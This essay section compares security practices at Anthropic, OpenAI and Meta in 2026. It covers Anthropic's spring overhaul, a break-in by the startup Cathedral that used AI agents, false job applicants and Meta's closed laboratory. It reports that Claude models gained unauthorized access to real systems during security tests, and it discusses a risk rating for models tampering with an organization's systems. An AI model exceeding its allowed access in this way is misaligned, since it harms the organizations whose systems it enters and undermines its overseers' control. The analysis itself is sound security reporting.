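Under the last goal, Anthropic aims to complete only most of its list, even though it writes that security depends on the weakest link. If the list had 40 items and the company finished 32, it could say it had met the goal even if the remaining eight included the easiest way for an attacker to get in.

All full-time Anthropic employees can read the unredacted roadmap, so they can hold managers to goals that outsiders cannot see. But Anthropic shortened the public version partly to keep details of its protections from attackers. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and a company of that size cannot assume that all of them are loyal. Anthropic could show every employee the goals and deadlines but limit descriptions of unfixed weaknesses to the people who fix them.

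### The overhaul of April 2026

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's security team concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Anthropic's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using AI agents on a scale that older access controls could not handle, and teams kept adding infrastructure. The security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security.

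Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Zoom, by contrast, had set its freeze at 90 days, regardless of how many repairs remained. Exit criteria give engineers who miss their old projects a reason to finish repairs, but also to declare them complete too soon. Anthropic does not list the criteria in its account or say who checked them.

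Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also made its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, whereas the ASL-3 limits would only have slowed a thief down. The company was still making these basic repairs eleven months after it introduced ASL-3, so it needed an overhaul despite its early commitments. Those commitments may have made the overhaul smaller, but there is no way to know how large it would have been without them.

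In July and August, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic blamed both a "failure of operational security" and the models' behavior. It had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, and had usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Its spring overhaul had missed some tests, especially those run by outside partners.

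Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July cases, because the internet connection was open by mistake in a partner's environment. That may be true of its own networks and access lists, but Anthropic had chosen how closely to supervise its partners, and it has since asked them to commit to stricter rules.

The same account contains a little evidence about habits. By the spring, teams were creating training environments, the simulated tasks a model practices on, faster than Anthropic could vet them. Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Automated monitors had flagged some of the faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Reviewers who see many false alarms may stop taking warnings seriously. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and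 trying to make the warnings more precise. The second measure matters more if reviewers had become used to false alarms.

Anthropic published all this on August 31, when it had good reason to show that it had acted before the incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer of engineers as a new step. However, Anthropic's May 5 note on the delayed goal already mentions a shift of resources to broad security improvements, which supports the earlier date.

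### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 it emerged that the security startup Cathedral had broken into some of Anthropic's systems. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting body, founded the company. Its researchers tried for several days to get in and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in through other suppliers' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages. Staff discussed new models in some of those messages, according to РБК-Україна's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*.

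Anthropic says Cathedral's agents reached only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, along with contact details of some customers and partners, but not source code or model weights. Its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty rules by not disclosing everything it had done. A spokesperson said there was no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*.

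Both companies had an interest in how the story sounded. Cathedral sells cyber operations to the US government and benefits from having a famous victim. The Washington Post published the story on October 26, the day Anthropic's plans to go public became official.

The two versions disagree mainly about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic's assurance about code and weights does not cover any training methods that staff had discussed on Slack. As at OpenAI, someone inside had warned about a weakness before outsiders used it. РБК-Україна reported that a developer who resigned in September had publicly accused Anthropic of taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on Slack.

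Cathedral's failed first attempt does not establish that the spring overhaul worked. Cathedral changed both its target and its method before the second attempt, so nobody can tell whether the agents would also have failed against Anthropic's own software.

Anthropic switched off the affected products until their suppliers confirmed fixing the flaws. Darin Fredde of the security firm Ridge Security gave Anthropic credit for noticing the intruders, but argued that an independent party should verify that the routes are closed. A company can also apply least privilege to its suppliers, so that an intruder who breaks into a program for tracking job candidates cannot use it to reach the chat.

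### False applicants and watched employees

Attackers can also apply for jobs at AI companies. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join, as Constantin reported. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* described both dangers in the October version of the filing.

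Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning about pressure on staff describes a possibility, so it is weak evidence that staff have been pressured. The sentence about applicants is good evidence that some people applied under false identities, because it describes the past and investors can sue over false statements. It does not show how many there were, who sent them or whether Anthropic hired any, and some may have wanted only the salary.

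Even good vetting will probably miss someone eventually. If 20 false applicants reach the final stage and the company has an independent 95% chance of catching each one (invented figures), the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. Anthropic therefore needs controls that work after hiring. It has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for insider risk, and it aims to create central records that AI could search for worrying behavior by employees and AI agents.

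Such monitoring could discourage honest employees from speaking up. An undated document from Anthropic lists three ways for staff to report safety concerns, including an anonymous channel for violations of the scaling policy. Employees may doubt that the channel is anonymous if the company records everything else they do. Anthropic could keep the channel outside the central records and have another firm run it. The company should also tell staff whether missing a roadmap goal counts as a violation, because more of its promises are now roadmap goals.

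### Meta's closed building

Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building in Menlo Park, California, that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarized. OpenAI restricts access to particular projects and rooms, while Anthropic's overhaul covered the whole company. Meta has separated one group, so its tens of thousands of other employees can keep working as they did before.

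A locked building keeps out people from other departments who might read a whiteboard or leave a recorder behind. Staff also learn from the rule for vice-presidents that rank does not replace a need to know. But the lock protects little if employees elsewhere can still open the laboratory's documents or search its chat. Constantin's summary of the report covers only the building. A locked building also would not stop a member of the laboratory from copying files, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

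The laboratory probably loses some useful help by being separated. An engineer who runs Meta's data centers may know why a training run keeps failing, but she will no longer hear about the problem over lunch. Suppose 500 researchers each get one useful answer a month from a chance conversation with someone in another department, and each answer saves a working day. If separation ended all those conversations, Meta would lose 500 working days a month, or the work of about 24 people. The real loss would be smaller because researchers can still call or write to people they know, but meeting new people would be harder.

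How much the laboratory loses by being separated also depends on what it studies. Other teams can help more with chips and networks, which the whole company uses, than with a new training method that only the laboratory studies. Meta could let named data center engineers work inside the laboratory for part of each week. To see whether separation slows the research, it could measure how long the laboratory waits for help from other teams.

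Researchers inside the building may share everything with one another, as they would at a small startup. This keeps much of the benefit of openness, but it also means that one recruited researcher could learn what everyone in the laboratory knows.

### Comparing the three

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the latest large change | Incidents in July 2026, judging by the timing | The security team's own assessment in April 2026 | The Financial Times report, as summarized, gives none |
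| Leadership | President and CISO reportedly made many daily decisions | Security team could override other work, including research | Senior vice-presidents need approval to enter |
| Access | Tented projects and separate repositories, but outsiders reached the monorepo | Fewer accounts with access to weights, but outsiders reached Slack | Closed building, with no details on digital access |
| Staff moved to security | A quarter of production engineers, according to one anonymous source | About 150 product engineers and some researchers, according to the company | No figure in the report |
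| Outside checking | Published review of the July attack by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | METR review planned in August; a trust can request outside reviews | No details in the report |

Anthropic began its overhaul before its incidents became known, while OpenAI reportedly transferred engineers after its own. This difference in timing is easy to exaggerate, because OpenAI had introduced tenting and other restrictions by 2025 without any public disaster. The staffing figures are not comparable, since a quarter of an unknown number of engineers could be more or fewer than 150.

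The public can check more of Anthropic's promises because the company publishes goals with dates and keeps old versions, which is the only reason outsiders know about the delayed security project. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing mistakes it did not have to disclose, as long as it is not leaving out the worst. But a company can be open about its security and still have weak security. Much of what is known about Anthropic also comes from Anthropic, whereas much of the record on OpenAI comes from prosecutors and unhappy employees, and that difference alone could make OpenAI look worse.

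Outside reviews have so far focused on what the models might do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the security of model weights in an appendix to its chapter on misbehaving models. After the summer's incidents, the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a category of risk that includes models tampering with an organization's systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*. This rating gives little information about whether a recruited employee could leave with a training method.

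The reviewers' independence also has limits. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers. But thezvi reads the stock market filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

The summer's test incidents cannot show which company had better habits. ITPro reports that one outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so some of the mistakes may have been Irregular's.

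The two intrusions are equally hard to compare. Hacktron reached OpenAI's code and Cathedral apparently did not reach Anthropic's, but that difference could be chance. If both companies had equally good security and each intrusion had an independent 50% chance of reaching code, exactly one of the two would reach it half the time. A fair comparison would need the same testers to attack all three companies several times, with the same budget and rules, and to include an attempt to get someone hired.
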